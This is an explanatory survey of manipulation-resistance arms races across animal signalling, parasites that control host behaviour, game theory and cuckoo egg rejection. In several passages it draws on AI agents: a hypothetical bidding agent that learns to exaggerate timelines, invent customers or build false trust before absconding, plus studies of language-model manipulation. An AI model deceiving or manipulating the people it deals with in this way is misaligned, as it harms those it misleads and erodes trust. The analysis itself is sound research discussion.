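# Arms races between manipulative and defensive learners: evidence from evolution, game theory and AI agents

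## What are manipulative and defensive learners, and when do they form an arms race?

A manipulative learner is an agent that learns or has evolved to exploit how others respond or learn. A defensive learner is an agent that learns in a way that limits what a manipulator can gain from it. Either can be an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Biologists, game theorists and AI researchers have each studied what happens when the two interact.

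Suppose a client picks contractors by their bids, and one bidding agent learns that it wins more jobs when it promises to finish six weeks' work in four. The client gets its work late and learns to add two weeks to whatever a bidder promises. The old exaggeration then stops winning jobs, so the bidder starts promising three weeks or inventing past customers, and the client starts calling those customers to check. Each has improved, but neither is obviously better off than at the start. Meanwhile, an honest firm that needs only four weeks loses work because the client assumes it will take six. The main questions are whether wary clients come to prevail, and what they and honest firms lose because of that wariness.

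### Manipulation, deception and teaching

Manipulation is acting on another agent's beliefs, behaviour or learning in a way that benefits the actor at the target's expense. Influence alone does not qualify. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many such systems are useful for exactly that reason. A navigation app that sends a driver around a traffic jam changes the driver's behaviour, but the driver gains by following it. The app manipulates the driver if it adds ten minutes to the trip to pass a restaurant that pays the app's owner, because the owner gains and the driver would have done better to ignore it. Deception is manipulation that works by giving the target a false or misleading picture. A parasite can manipulate its host without deception, by acting directly on the host's nervous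 system.

Teaching is harder to distinguish from manipulation, because a teacher also tries to change what someone learns. Biologists use Caro and Hauser's functional definition, described in *The cultural evolution of teaching*. Under this definition, a knowledgeable individual teaches if it changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive one, to its own detriment or at least without immediate benefit, and the naive individual learns more easily as a result. Game theorists use "strategic teaching" for something that may be nearly the opposite. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) describe it as sophisticated agents tampering with the evidence from which their opponents learn, in order to change what those opponents later believe and do. Strategic teaching is manipulation when the opponent loses by it.

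Researchers who test language models usually define manipulation by its method rather than its result. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason, whether or not the target ends up worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and notes that this is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Under such a definition, a kindly lie counts as manipulation, though it would not on the payoff view. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the DeepMind study also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

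The payoff view suits a comparison across fields because it does not require intent, so it applies equally to a cuckoo and a trading algorithm. However, it requires knowing what the target would have earned by ignoring the manipulator, which is easy to calculate in a mathematical model but has to be estimated in the wild.

### Signals as manipulation and mind-reading

Early researchers of animal behaviour thought signals passed on information for the general good, according to Beecher's *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (2021). In 1978, the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued instead that selection shapes a signaller to change the receiver's behaviour to the signaller's own advantage, whether the receiver gains or loses. Beecher objects that this version left the receiver passive. If obeying a signal harms receivers, they should evolve "sales resistance".

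Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, corrected the omission six years later by giving the receiver the role of mind-reader. Mind-reading here means predicting what another animal will do, and implies nothing about thoughts. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, explains it with two dogs. A dog that notices another's bared teeth and runs away has predicted an attack from a movement that tends to come before biting. But once dogs run from bared teeth, a weak dog with no inclination to fight can bare its teeth and scare off a rival. Krebs and Dawkins thought that manipulation commonly starts this way, because the receiver's habit of reading others gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They expected receivers to become sceptical in response, and signals to become ever more extravagant. Where the two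 parties share an interest, they expected signals that take as little effort and are as quiet as detection allows, and named these "conspiratorial whispers".

This prediction had no formal model until Noble built one. In his simplest game, the signaller knows something the receiver does not, such as whether there is food nearby, and may send a signal that lowers its own payoff. The receiver sees only the signal and can ignore it. Signalling evolved only where it benefited both parties, and signallers then used one of the two signals that lowered their payoff least. The predicted arms race never started. In a more elaborate simulation, where signal strength varied continuously, signals did lower the signaller's payoff less as the parties' interests became more aligned, so part of the prediction survives. But the simple game shows that manipulation can last only if responding to the signal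 benefits the receiver on average, because otherwise the receiver will stop responding.

Fleeing at alarm calls is such a response. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit of food by fleeing and the equivalent of 50 by staying put when there really is a leopard. It is then better off running if more than one call in fifty is genuine, so callers could lie nine times in ten and listeners should still run. Each false call is manipulation, because the listener would have done better to stay put that time. But the rule "run at alarms" is still worth keeping, so useful resistance has to be selective.

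Low-ranking wild tufted capuchins give predator calls near food that dominant animals monopolise, and listeners often ignore the calls there. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, recorded such calls in Argentina and played them back away from the contested food. The monkeys reacted to them as often as to calls set off by a predator, which suggests that listeners judge the calls by the situation rather than the sound. It is unclear whether they ignore calls near food because of the deception, since monkeys competing for food may pay less attention to every signal.

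### Two timescales of resistance

Resistance is any trait or learning rule that reduces the effect of manipulation on its bearer. It can arise within one lifetime, when an agent learns which signals or senders to discount. For example, Siberian jays live in territorial groups, and neighbours sometimes intrude and give false warnings to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding birds. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the voice belonged to a former member of their own group than to a neighbour or a stranger. This response draws on a bird's experience of particular individuals.

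Resistance can also arise across generations, when selection acts on how birds learn. Selection can change how much evidence a bird needs before it flees, how long it distrusts a caller that has deceived it, and whether it attends to the caller's identity at all. The same distinction applies to the clients. A client that lowers its rating of a bidder after a late job has learned. If credulous clients go bankrupt and wary ones stay in business, the clients as a group become warier even though no individual client has.

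Lifetime learning is fast, but an individual learns from a deception only if it survives and finds out that it was deceived. Selection works whenever resistant types do better on average, so it can produce defences that no individual could have worked out, but it is too slow to keep up with a trick that changes every week. Manipulators can also exploit lifetime learning even when it works as it should, because a naive learner updates as if the others were a fixed part of its environment. A bidder that knows this can deliver three small jobs early, let the client conclude that it is reliable, and then disappear with the deposit on a large one.

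### What an arms race requires

An arms race is a process in which each side's adaptation selects for a counter-adaptation on the other side. Dawkins and Krebs gave the standard account in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which leads to a counter-adaptation, and if this happens reciprocally, escalation may follow. Learning can drive an arms race as well as inheritance.

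An arms race first requires a conflict of interest. Noble defines this by how a successful signal affects the fitness of the sender and the receiver. Their interests conflict when one gains and the other loses, and the signal is manipulative when the sender gains and the receiver loses. Both sides must also vary. If every client runs the same procedure and cannot alter it, neither selection nor learning can change how clients respond. Finally, the responses must be reciprocal, so that the bidder's new trick makes a different client policy advantageous, and that policy in turn makes a different trick advantageous.

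Many supposed arms races fail the last condition, that each side adapts in response to the other. A manipulator that improves against a target that never adapts is solving a fixed problem. In the bidding experiment in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for example, the bidders revised their strategies but the client model stayed the same. It is also not enough for both sides to improve. If a software firm upgrades the model behind both bidders and clients, both will perform better, but neither will have changed in response to the other.

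Real arms races can be uneven, and they don't always last. Dawkins and Krebs described one source of imbalance, the life-dinner principle, in which the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. For example, a rabbit that is caught loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch it loses only a meal. They also listed several possible outcomes of an arms race, including extinction, a point at which neither side gains by further change, and endless cycling.

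Which of these occurs depends a lot on how much each side's adaptations harm it in other ways. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved together with a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria grew more resistant and the viruses more infectious. Later, types of each kept replacing one another, but overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising, apparently because the harmful side effects of resistance had built up. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance harms the bacteria more, this turnover began without any escalation.

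### Best responses, replicator dynamics and stability

Models of these contests use a few tools from game theory. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, is the standard game for illustrating it.

| Payoffs (row player, column player) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
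| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the best response to either move. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the best response. Suppose that after every round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, which makes ten rounds on average, and that the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Steady cooperation earns an average of 10 × 3 = 30. Steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine further rounds expected, or 14 in all. Alternating between the two earns about 26. Cooperation is now the best response, even though the payoffs in each round are the same, because the opponent's moves depend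 on the player's. A player can use this kind of leverage to sustain cooperation or to extort.

Replicator dynamics describe how a population changes when strategies with above-average payoff become more common, which can happen without any individual changing its behaviour. If a strategy has share *x* and earns *f*, and the population average is *F*, its share changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *F*). Suppose 90 per cent of a population playing single rounds are cooperators. A cooperator earns 2.7 on average and a defector 4.6, while the population average is 2.89. The cooperators' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.9 × (2.7 − 2.89), or about −0.17 per unit of time, and keeps falling until almost none are left.

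A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. The common strategy must earn more against itself than the alternative earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, the common strategy must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the single-round game because a defector earns 1 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 0 against a defector.

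In the repeated game, tit for tat resists rare defectors because tit-for-tat players earn 30 against each other, while a defector earns 14 against them. But unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players also earn 30 against each other, so selection doesn't remove the cooperators, and their number may grow by chance. A player that always defects earns 50 against each cooperator. Once cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population, a defector averages more than 30 and defectors can invade. A defence may therefore decay while nobody is attacking, even if having it doesn't lower a player's score.

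### What plays the part of selection among AI agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection: variation, heredity, and some variants propagating more than others. Copying successful agents is the clearest way to meet them. In the study, language-model agents answer arithmetic problems in a market, and new agents are created by copying the system prompts (standing instructions) of successful ones, with mutations. A control condition keeps the copying and mutation but removes the incentives. This is a sensible precaution because mutations may push prompts in a particular direction even without incentives, and an observer could mistake that drift for selection.

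Training has a similar effect to natural selection, but it usually adjusts one network step by step towards higher reward instead of selecting among many random variants. Users also select when they keep one assistant and drop another, but they select for what pleases or convinces them. A bidder that charms its clients will therefore spread even if its work is late, until the clients connect the lateness with the charm.

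The analogy with biology is weak in other ways. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares selection among existing models or agents to Darwinian evolution, and the passing of learned improvements to later models to Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Where agents inherit what their predecessors learned, the two timescales of resistance merge, because a lesson that one client learns can be in every copy of it the next day. Another difference is that people will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing resources and hence which lineages grow, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes. A developer can keep a gullible agent because it is cheap to run, or retrain it before it has lost much. The defending side may also lack variety. If thousands of clients run on one model with the same instructions,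 a trick that works on one is likely to work on most of them, and there is no wary minority for selection to favour.

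## How do hosts resist parasites that control their behaviour, and why do many fail?

Parasites have been changing their hosts' behaviour for hundreds of millions of years. Del Giudice (2019) estimates in *Invisible Designers* that this ability has evolved independently at least 20 times. Hosts have had as long to evolve defences, yet crickets still jump into ponds and drown when the worms inside them are ready to leave. Biologists have studied the parasites' methods in detail but have paid little attention to how hosts' nervous systems might resist them.

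### Three routes to a host's behaviour

A parasite can change its host's behaviour without entering the brain, because the host's immune system already influences behaviour. A sick animal moves and eats less partly because its immune cells release signalling molecules (cytokines) that act on the brain. A parasite that triggers or suppresses these signals also changes the behaviour they cause. One fluke, for example, makes its snail host secrete a cytokine that stops the snail laying eggs, which leaves more energy for the fluke to grow.

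Other parasites drug the host's nervous system. The jewel wasp stings a cockroach and injects venom into its brain. The venom contains dopamine, opioid-like compounds and substances that block the receptors for octopamine, an insect counterpart of noradrenaline. The cockroach grooms itself vigorously for about half an hour while the wasp looks for a nest. By the time the wasp returns, the cockroach is lethargic. It lets the wasp bite off its antennae and lead it to the nest, where the wasp's young eat it.

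A stung cockroach loses the drive to start walking, but it is not paralysed. *Mind Control* (Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel, 2018) reports that it can still fly, groom and turn itself over. In water it makes well-coordinated swimming movements, although it gives up sooner than other cockroaches. The venom goes into two parts of the brain, and injecting it into either one is enough to reduce walking. One of them, the central complex, normally helps to start walking. Injecting the anaesthetic procaine there also reduced walking, which suggests that the venom works by silencing the region.

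*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, has to get from a rodent into a cat to complete its life cycle, which happens when the cat eats the rodent (trophic transmission). Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, and some become attracted to it. Cysts in the rat's brain release an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine, so infected neurons make more dopamine. In male rats, the parasite also invades the testes and raises testosterone, which increases the hormone vasopressin in a part of the brain involved in fear. Nobody has fully explained how these changes combine. Extra dopamine alone can't explain the loss of fear, because rats given a drug that raises dopamine become more fearful.

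Parasites can also act through a third route, the host's genes and proteins. One virus causes its caterpillar host's cells to make a viral enzyme that inactivates the hormone that normally controls the caterpillar's daily climb up and down the tree. Without this hormone, the caterpillar stays high up, dies there and bursts, scattering virus below. These routes overlap a good deal. In rats with *Toxoplasma*, for instance, testosterone seems to affect vasopressin by changing how active its gene is.

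### When a useful change is not manipulation

A change in the host that benefits the parasite may still be the host's own best response to infection. In *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation*, Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023) modelled a young fish with a parasite that only drained its energy. They calculated which hormone levels would give the fish the best chance of surviving to adulthood, and found that an infected fish did best with more of the hormones that control appetite, growth and metabolism. With these levels it foraged more, grew faster and ran a higher risk of meeting a predator, but it was less likely to die than an infected fish that behaved like an uninfected one. A biologist who saw this behaviour in a lake might well conclude that the parasite was steering the fish towards its next host, although the modelled parasite had no means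 of doing so.

Injury alone may also produce some of the effects. Paper wasps infected with the insect parasite *Xenos vesparum* desert their nests and gather elsewhere, where the parasites mate. *Zombies without puppeteers* (Starks, 2026) describes an old pilot experiment in which researchers put a 2-millimetre piece of sterile nylon into the abdomens of healthy workers. Six of the 13 wasps with implants deserted their nests, compared with one of 13 that the researchers only anaesthetised and handled. The samples were small, and the control wasps were not pierced, so the wound could matter more than the implant. Still, the nylon could not have controlled the wasps chemically. Starks suggests that *Xenos* may trigger behaviour that healthy females of the species already show when they leave their nests to overwinter.

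The review *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* (2025) describes growing evidence that such by-products can be precursors of adaptive manipulation. If sick hosts happen to behave in a way that spreads the parasite, selection can favour parasites that strengthen that behaviour.

The largest recent survey, Hafer‐Hahmann (2026), *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, cannot separate the two, but it does show how much behaviour changes. It combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that reach their next host by being eaten. Mature worms, which are ready to move to that host, increased their current hosts' vulnerability to predators by about 0.72 standard deviations. Immature worms had no clear effect, although theory predicts that they should protect their hosts. These estimates may be too high, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones,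 a strong sign of publication bias. Mature worms also had a smaller effect in experimental infections (0.47) than in natural ones (0.85), possibly because animals that already take risks are more likely to pick up worms in the wild.

### Four possible kinds of defence

Del Giudice sorts the ways a brain might resist manipulation into four groups: restricting access, making manipulation use more of the parasite's resources, complicating signals and increasing robustness. Most of the mechanisms he lists certainly exist. He hypothesises that parasites helped shape them, but nearly all of them have other functions that might explain them without parasites.

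The most obvious defence is to keep parasites and their chemicals out of the brain. The blood-brain barrier stops many microbes and pumps dopamine and various foreign substances back into the blood. Hosts can also use decoys. Several bacteria attach to human cells through a surface molecule called CEACAM1. Some white blood cells carry a close copy, CEACAM3, which causes the cell to swallow whatever binds to it. This favours bacteria that bind only to CEACAM1, which in turn favours a better copy. The gene for CEACAM3 is one of the fastest-evolving in the human genome. This arms race is over infection, though, and nobody has yet shown that the brain has decoys against parasites that control behaviour.

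Parasites can get through the blood-brain barrier at its weak points. A host can't close them all, because nerves have to pass through and the brain needs hormones from the blood. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness may enter where immune cells do, and the jewel wasp pierces the barrier with its sting. Some hosts avoid parasites instead. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (De Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) describes leaf-cutter ants that switch to foraging at night when a parasitic fly is hunting them by day.

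A host can also make its signals take more energy to fake. If its neurons have fewer or less sensitive receptors, or break a signalling chemical down faster, a parasite has to produce more of the chemical for the same effect. The host has to produce more as well, but it is usually much bigger and has more energy available. Suppose a signal takes 1 unit of energy, and the host has 10,000 units while the parasite has 10. If the host becomes ten times less sensitive, the signal takes 10 units, which is 0.1 per cent of the host's energy and all of the parasite's.

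Parasites probably respond by getting the host to supply the chemical signals. *Toxoplasma* supplies an enzyme and lets the rat's neurons make the dopamine. Certain wasp larvae raise octopamine in caterpillars by slowing its breakdown. Parasites can also share the work of making a signal by infecting a host in larger numbers. The jewel wasp does inject dopamine or something like it, but it is not much smaller than the cockroach it attacks and can make enough. Del Giudice adds that some signals may be toxic as a defence against manipulation. Dopamine and nitric oxide can both damage cells, which might deter a microbe from making them, but they can damage the host's neurons too.

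If signals that take a lot of resources to produce did force most parasites to switch to indirect methods, the defence now brings the host little benefit. Selection may since have removed it, or it may have become so embedded in how the brain works that it persists, using resources without helping the host.

Complicated signals are harder for parasites to imitate. Injecting serotonin is enough to make gammarids (small shrimp-like crustaceans) behave as if they had parasitic worms. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, full egg-laying requires both serotonin and a second molecule, so a parasite would have to supply both. A signal can also depend on timing. Pulses of one reproductive hormone stimulate the system that controls the sex glands, but a steady supply shuts it down. To imitate the pulses, microbes would have to release the hormone in synchrony and at the right frequency. Del Giudice cites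 a model by Chastain and colleagues in which the time a parasite needs to break a signalling code rises steeply as the code becomes more complex, in some cases exponentially.

Hosts might also resist by using different signals from one another, so that a trick that works on one fails on the next. In a market where thousands of clients run on the same model, by contrast, one trick could work on all of them. But random variation in how a brain develops is often harmful, and more elaborate signals need more parts, each of which can break down. A parasite can also bypass these defences by changing the genes or proteins that produce the signals.

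The last group of defences limits the damage once a parasite has got in. If several pathways control the same behaviour, a parasite that takes over one of them achieves little. If different behaviours run on separate pathways, the parasite has to take over each one, but the host also finds it harder to coordinate its own behaviour. Many biological systems compromise by routing separate pathways through a small shared hub, which makes the hub the best place to attack. Parasites often target dopamine and serotonin, which affect many behaviours at once.

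The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working...*, likes the theory but notes that some obvious targets look undefended. Amphetamines reliably raise dopamine, in his view without much tolerance, and antipsychotics reliably lower its effect. Corticosteroids suppress the immune system, and the body seems to have no counter to them. Where tolerance to a drug does develop, he thinks it may come from the body's general tendency to restore its normal state. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a pharmaceutical factory can supply doses that no microbe has the resources to make, so a defence that works by making manipulation use more of a parasite's resources would not stop a drug. The second is harder to answer, because a feedback loop that evolved to smooth out everyday fluctuations would also resist a parasite, and brains would look very similar whichever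 pressure had shaped them.

### Why tight control makes a host inflexible

Feedback resists manipulation by pushing a signal back towards its normal level, or set point. In the simplest loop, an outside push of size *d* moves the signal by *d*/(1 + *g*), where the gain *g* measures how strongly the loop responds. If a parasite would raise dopamine by 6 units without feedback, it raises it by 3 units when the gain is 1 and by only 1 unit when the gain is 5.

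But the loop responds the same way whatever causes the push. If the smell of food normally pushes dopamine up by 6 too, the animal's response to food also shrinks from 3 units to 1. The host has become harder to manipulate by becoming less responsive to everything that uses the same channel. A learner that updates slowly to protect itself makes a similar trade-off. A host could avoid this by moving its set point whenever food is present, but a parasite could then attack the mechanism that moves it.

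A strong loop can also become unstable if it reacts late. If it corrects by two and a half times the amount needed, an excess of 10 becomes a shortfall of 15, and then an excess of 22.5. Del Giudice notes that high gain protects a system well against slow disturbances but makes it fragile under rapid ones, which a parasite could exploit. Parasites might also interfere with the receptors the loop uses to measure the signal.

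If infection is common enough, selection can adjust hosts in advance to offset the parasite's effect. Suppose an animal does best with a serotonin level of 10, and a parasite raises the level by 3. If every animal is infected, the best baseline is 7. If a proportion *p* is infected, and the harm grows with the square of the distance from 10, the best baseline is 10 − 3*p*. When 90% of animals are infected, the best baseline is 7.3. Infected animals then have a level of 10.3, which is close to ideal, while the few healthy ones remain at 7.3, well below it.

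Biologists call this evolved dependence, because the host now functions properly only when the parasite is present. The client who adds two weeks to every bidder's promise has made the same adjustment, and so misjudges honest bidders. Adjusting in advance also favours stronger manipulation, since a parasite that raises serotonin by 4 will now do better than one that raises it by 3.

Where infection comes and goes, a host does better to adjust only when it detects signs of infection. Del Giudice suggests that some of the lethargy of sick animals may be such a defence, because a host that barely moves is hard to drive into a new habitat. However, the detection system uses energy and gives parasites another target.

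### Selecting copepods for resistance

Hafer‐Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, tested directly whether a host, the tiny crustacean *Macrocyclops albidus* (a copepod), can evolve resistance to manipulation. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives in copepods before it moves into fish. While the tapeworm is too young to infect a fish, it makes the copepod less active, which keeps both away from predators. Once it can infect a fish, it makes the copepod more active, so a fish is more likely to eat the copepod.

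To measure manipulation, Hafer-Hahmann dropped plates of copepods by about 3 millimetres to simulate an attack, and recorded how much of a 90-second period each animal spent moving. Each copepod was tested on three days before the worm could infect a fish and on three days after, and the measure was the rise in activity between the two sets of tests. Using the rise instead of the level was meant to avoid simply selecting lively or sluggish animals.

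The experiment began with 463 male copepods exposed to the tapeworm, of which 159 became infected. A randomly chosen quarter of the infected survivors founded a control line. Of the rest, the most strongly manipulated third founded a susceptible line and the least manipulated third founded a resistant line. Each line had three separate populations, with at most ten fathers in each. Selection continued in the next two generations, and the experiment ended with a test of the third generation, using 77 infected copepods from the control line, 75 from the susceptible line and 88 from the resistant line. The worms always came from the same unselected stock.

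Selection was strong, although it acted only on males. The fathers of the resistant line scored 0.18 to 0.30 below their population's average, on a scale where individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18. The response to selection was much smaller. Susceptible copepods showed more manipulation than resistant ones (*p* = 0.019), but neither line differed reliably from the controls. Judging from the test statistics and sample sizes, infected copepods from the susceptible and resistant lines differed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over the whole experiment.

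Even this gap was not all due to resistance. The susceptible copepods were more active in general, and the difference between the lines was not detectably larger in infected animals than in uninfected ones. Young worms seem to have suppressed activity about equally well in active and sluggish copepods, while older worms were less able to raise it. A copepod that was already sluggish therefore showed a smaller rise and counted as resistant, even if the worm affected it as much as any other. Selection had partly changed baseline activity, despite a measure designed to prevent that.

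Some results suggest that real resistance might have evolved with more time. After the first generation of selection, the difference between the resistant and susceptible lines faded in uninfected copepods but persisted in those with mature worms. But in the last generation, resistant copepods with mature worms were about as active as the controls, and only the susceptible line differed. Selection had no detectable effect on how often the worms infected copepods or how large the worms grew.

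In a similar experiment, Hafer-Hahmann applied selection to the tapeworms but not the copepods. The worms' effect on their hosts changed within a few generations, which suggests that manipulation can evolve faster than resistance in this pair of species. These experiments are not evidence about coevolution, because each held one side constant.

### Why hosts often fall behind

The life-dinner principle predicts that hosts should do better than this. Dawkins and Krebs argued that the rabbit should be ahead of the fox because it has more to lose from a single chase. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) tested this argument with a mathematical model in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* and found that it often fails because it leaves out how many chases each animal is in.

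In their model, each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time and succeeds with probability *p*, and there are *R* prey for every predator. An individual prey animal dies at the rate *m* + *ap*/*R*, where *m* covers deaths from other causes. A predator dies at the rate *n* + *b*/(*ap*), where *n* again covers other causes and *b* is its sensitivity to starvation. Fitness is proportional to lifespan, so selection is stronger on whichever side gains the larger percentage of lifespan from a small improvement in its chances. That is the prey only if

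*b* < (*ap*)² × *n*/(*mR*).

The more prey there are per predator, the harder this condition is to meet. Suppose that *a*, *m* and *n* are all 1, half of attacks succeed, and *b* is 0.1. The table shows how much longer each animal lives if it shifts the chance of capture by one percentage point in its own favour.

| Prey per predator | Gain in prey lifespan | Gain in predator lifespan |
|---|---|---|
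| 1 | 0.67% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.33% |

When predators and prey are equally numerous, selection is twice as strong on the prey as on the predator, as the life-dinner principle predicts. But it becomes more than three times as strong on the predator when there are ten prey per predator. This is the rare-enemy effect, in which a common animal evolves little in response to an enemy it seldom meets.

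Parasites that control behaviour have an even greater advantage. A fox that misses a rabbit can try another, but a tapeworm that never gets into a fish can't complete its life cycle. Most hosts, however, may never meet the parasite. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* (Lapchin and Guillemaud, 2005) describes the same reversal for parasitoids, insects such as the jewel wasp whose young kill their host. All parasitoids have to overcome a host's defences, while some hosts never encounter a parasitoid.

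Suppose a host has a chance *q* of being infected, manipulation would destroy a share *L* of its reproduction, and a defence prevents a fraction *e* of that loss but reduces every host's reproduction by a share *c*, infected or not. The defence spreads only if *qLe* is greater than *c*. If 2 per cent of hosts are infected, manipulation destroys all their remaining reproduction, and the defence works half the time, it saves 0.02 × 1 × 0.5, or 1 per cent of reproduction. A defence that reduces reproduction by more than that will disappear, even though the parasite is deadly. Infection with *Schistocephalus* seems to be rare among wild copepods, so selection for resistance is probably much weaker in nature than it was in the laboratory.

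The same inequality covers several of the limits that Del Giudice discusses. *L* is small if a parasite kills its host only after the host has reproduced, or if the host is a worker ant, which doesn't reproduce and whose death barely affects the colony. For an insect with a tiny brain, *c* is high, because extra pathways and error correction take up energy and space that it doesn't have. Del Giudice uses this to explain why the most elaborate cases of manipulation involve ants, small crustaceans and snails, and why there are no established cases in humans beyond simple symptoms such as coughing. Rabies is a problem for this argument, since it produces coordinated changes in human behaviour even though people hardly ever pass it on.

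Hafer‐Hahmann's 2026 survey of parasitic worms does not clearly support the argument either. Neither host size nor lifespan helped to predict how strongly worms changed host behaviour. But the survey measured the strength of the changes, and Del Giudice's claim is mainly about their complexity. Researchers may also have chosen to study species in which the changes are dramatic, which would hide any large hosts that resist well.

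Parasites often have much shorter generations than their hosts, which should help them adapt faster. But when McLean and colleagues modelled the evolution of running speed in predators and prey, either side could end up ahead, and it was not always the one with shorter generations. The advantage of shorter generations may be smaller still for manipulation. A microbe can go through many generations inside one rat, which helps it adapt to the rat's immune system. But Del Giudice points out that selection tests the microbe's ability to get the rat eaten only once per rat, however fast the microbe divides.

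Selection also needs heritable differences to act on, and there is some evidence that hosts have them. Hafer‐Hahmann cites a study of gammarids in which populations with a long history of exposure to a parasitic worm were less affected by it than a population that had never met it. Hafer‐Hahmann also cites a study that found heritable differences in resistance among wasps that carry a behaviour-changing virus. These wasps lay their eggs in fly larvae, and the virus makes them use larvae that already contain a wasp egg. This lets the virus spread from one young wasp to another, but only one wasp can emerge from each larva. *Competitive outcome of multiple infections in a behavior‐manipulating virus/wasp interaction* describes a model in which the best rate of laying in occupied larvae is always higher for the virus than for the wasp, so the conflict persists. In the copepods, variation may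 exist mainly between populations, which would leave little for selection to act on within any one of them.

The side effects of resistance can stop it from evolving even when hosts have the necessary variation. This apparently happened when bacteria and viruses evolved together in the experiments that Brockhurst and colleagues reviewed. Those viruses kill bacteria without controlling their behaviour, but the same limit should apply to any defence that a host has to maintain all the time. For example, some caterpillars eat toxic plants whether or not they are infected, according to de Roode and Lefèvre. They survive better when parasitic flies are present, but they convert food into growth less efficiently.

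Resistance may also help a host less after manipulation has begun, because some of the effects may remain once the parasite is gone. In *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset used a laser to kill parasitic worms inside living gammarids, and the changes the worms had caused were only partly reversed.

Finally, a host usually has more than one enemy. Lapchin and Guillemaud argue that a parasitoid can specialise in the hosts it chooses, while a host can't choose its attackers and needs a defence that works against many of them. Fruit fly larvae, for example, enclose a foreign egg, even an artificial one, in a capsule of cells. The wasps that attack them have evolved several specialised ways to avoid this, including eggs whose surface resembles the larva's own tissue. Lapchin and Guillemaud hypothesise that the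 parasitoid will adapt faster and win more often the longer the contest lasts. This should hold less well where a single parasite does most of the damage, because the host can then specialise too.

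## When does learning help a host to detect a cheat, and when does it backfire?

Brood parasites are animals that leave others to raise their young. A female common cuckoo usually removes one egg from the nest of a smaller bird, the host, and lays one of her own there. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs and chicks, and the host feeds it for two to three weeks. The brown-headed cowbird of North America also lays in other birds' nests, but its chicks often grow up alongside some of the host's.

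Many birds that host cuckoos inspect their clutch and throw out eggs that look wrong. To do this, they need to know what their own eggs look like. Some species seem to learn this from the eggs in their nest, which may already include a cuckoo's.

### The acceptance threshold

A host's own eggs vary in appearance, and a cuckoo egg that mimics them well may fall within that variation. The host therefore needs an acceptance threshold, which is how unusual an egg must look before the host rejects it. A stricter threshold keeps out more cuckoo eggs but causes more false alarms, in which the host throws out one of its own eggs.

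Suppose a host loses 4 chicks whenever it raises a cuckoo. It detects and rejects 80 per cent of cuckoo eggs, but in 10 per cent of nests without a cuckoo egg it throws out one of its own by mistake. If cuckoos lay in a share *p* of nests, rejection saves an average of 0.8 × 4 × *p* chicks per nest and loses 0.1 × (1 − *p*). Rejecting eggs is worthwhile only if 3.2*p* is greater than 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 3 per cent. Below that, the host does better to accept every egg, even though a cuckoo destroys the whole brood and a mistaken rejection loses only one egg.

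A stricter host might detect 95 per cent of foreign eggs but raise a false alarm in 40 per cent of nests without one. The table shows how many chicks each host gains or loses per nest, compared with a host that accepts every egg.

| Nests with a cuckoo egg | Detects 80%, false alarms in 10% | Detects 95%, false alarms in 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| 15% | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| 50% | +1.55 | +1.70 |

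The stricter host does better only if cuckoos lay in more than a third of nests. A host that could adjust its threshold to the local risk would therefore do better than one with a fixed threshold.

### Equilibrium or evolutionary lag

Many hosts accept a large share of foreign eggs, and biologists have two explanations for this. The evolutionary-lag explanation is that hosts have not yet had time to evolve stronger rejection, perhaps because the parasite arrived recently. The equilibrium explanation is that a stricter host would lose more by mistakenly rejecting its own eggs than it would save by rejecting more foreign ones. If the lag explanation is right, rejection should become more common over time, whereas at an equilibrium it should change only if the parasites or the risk of meeting them change.

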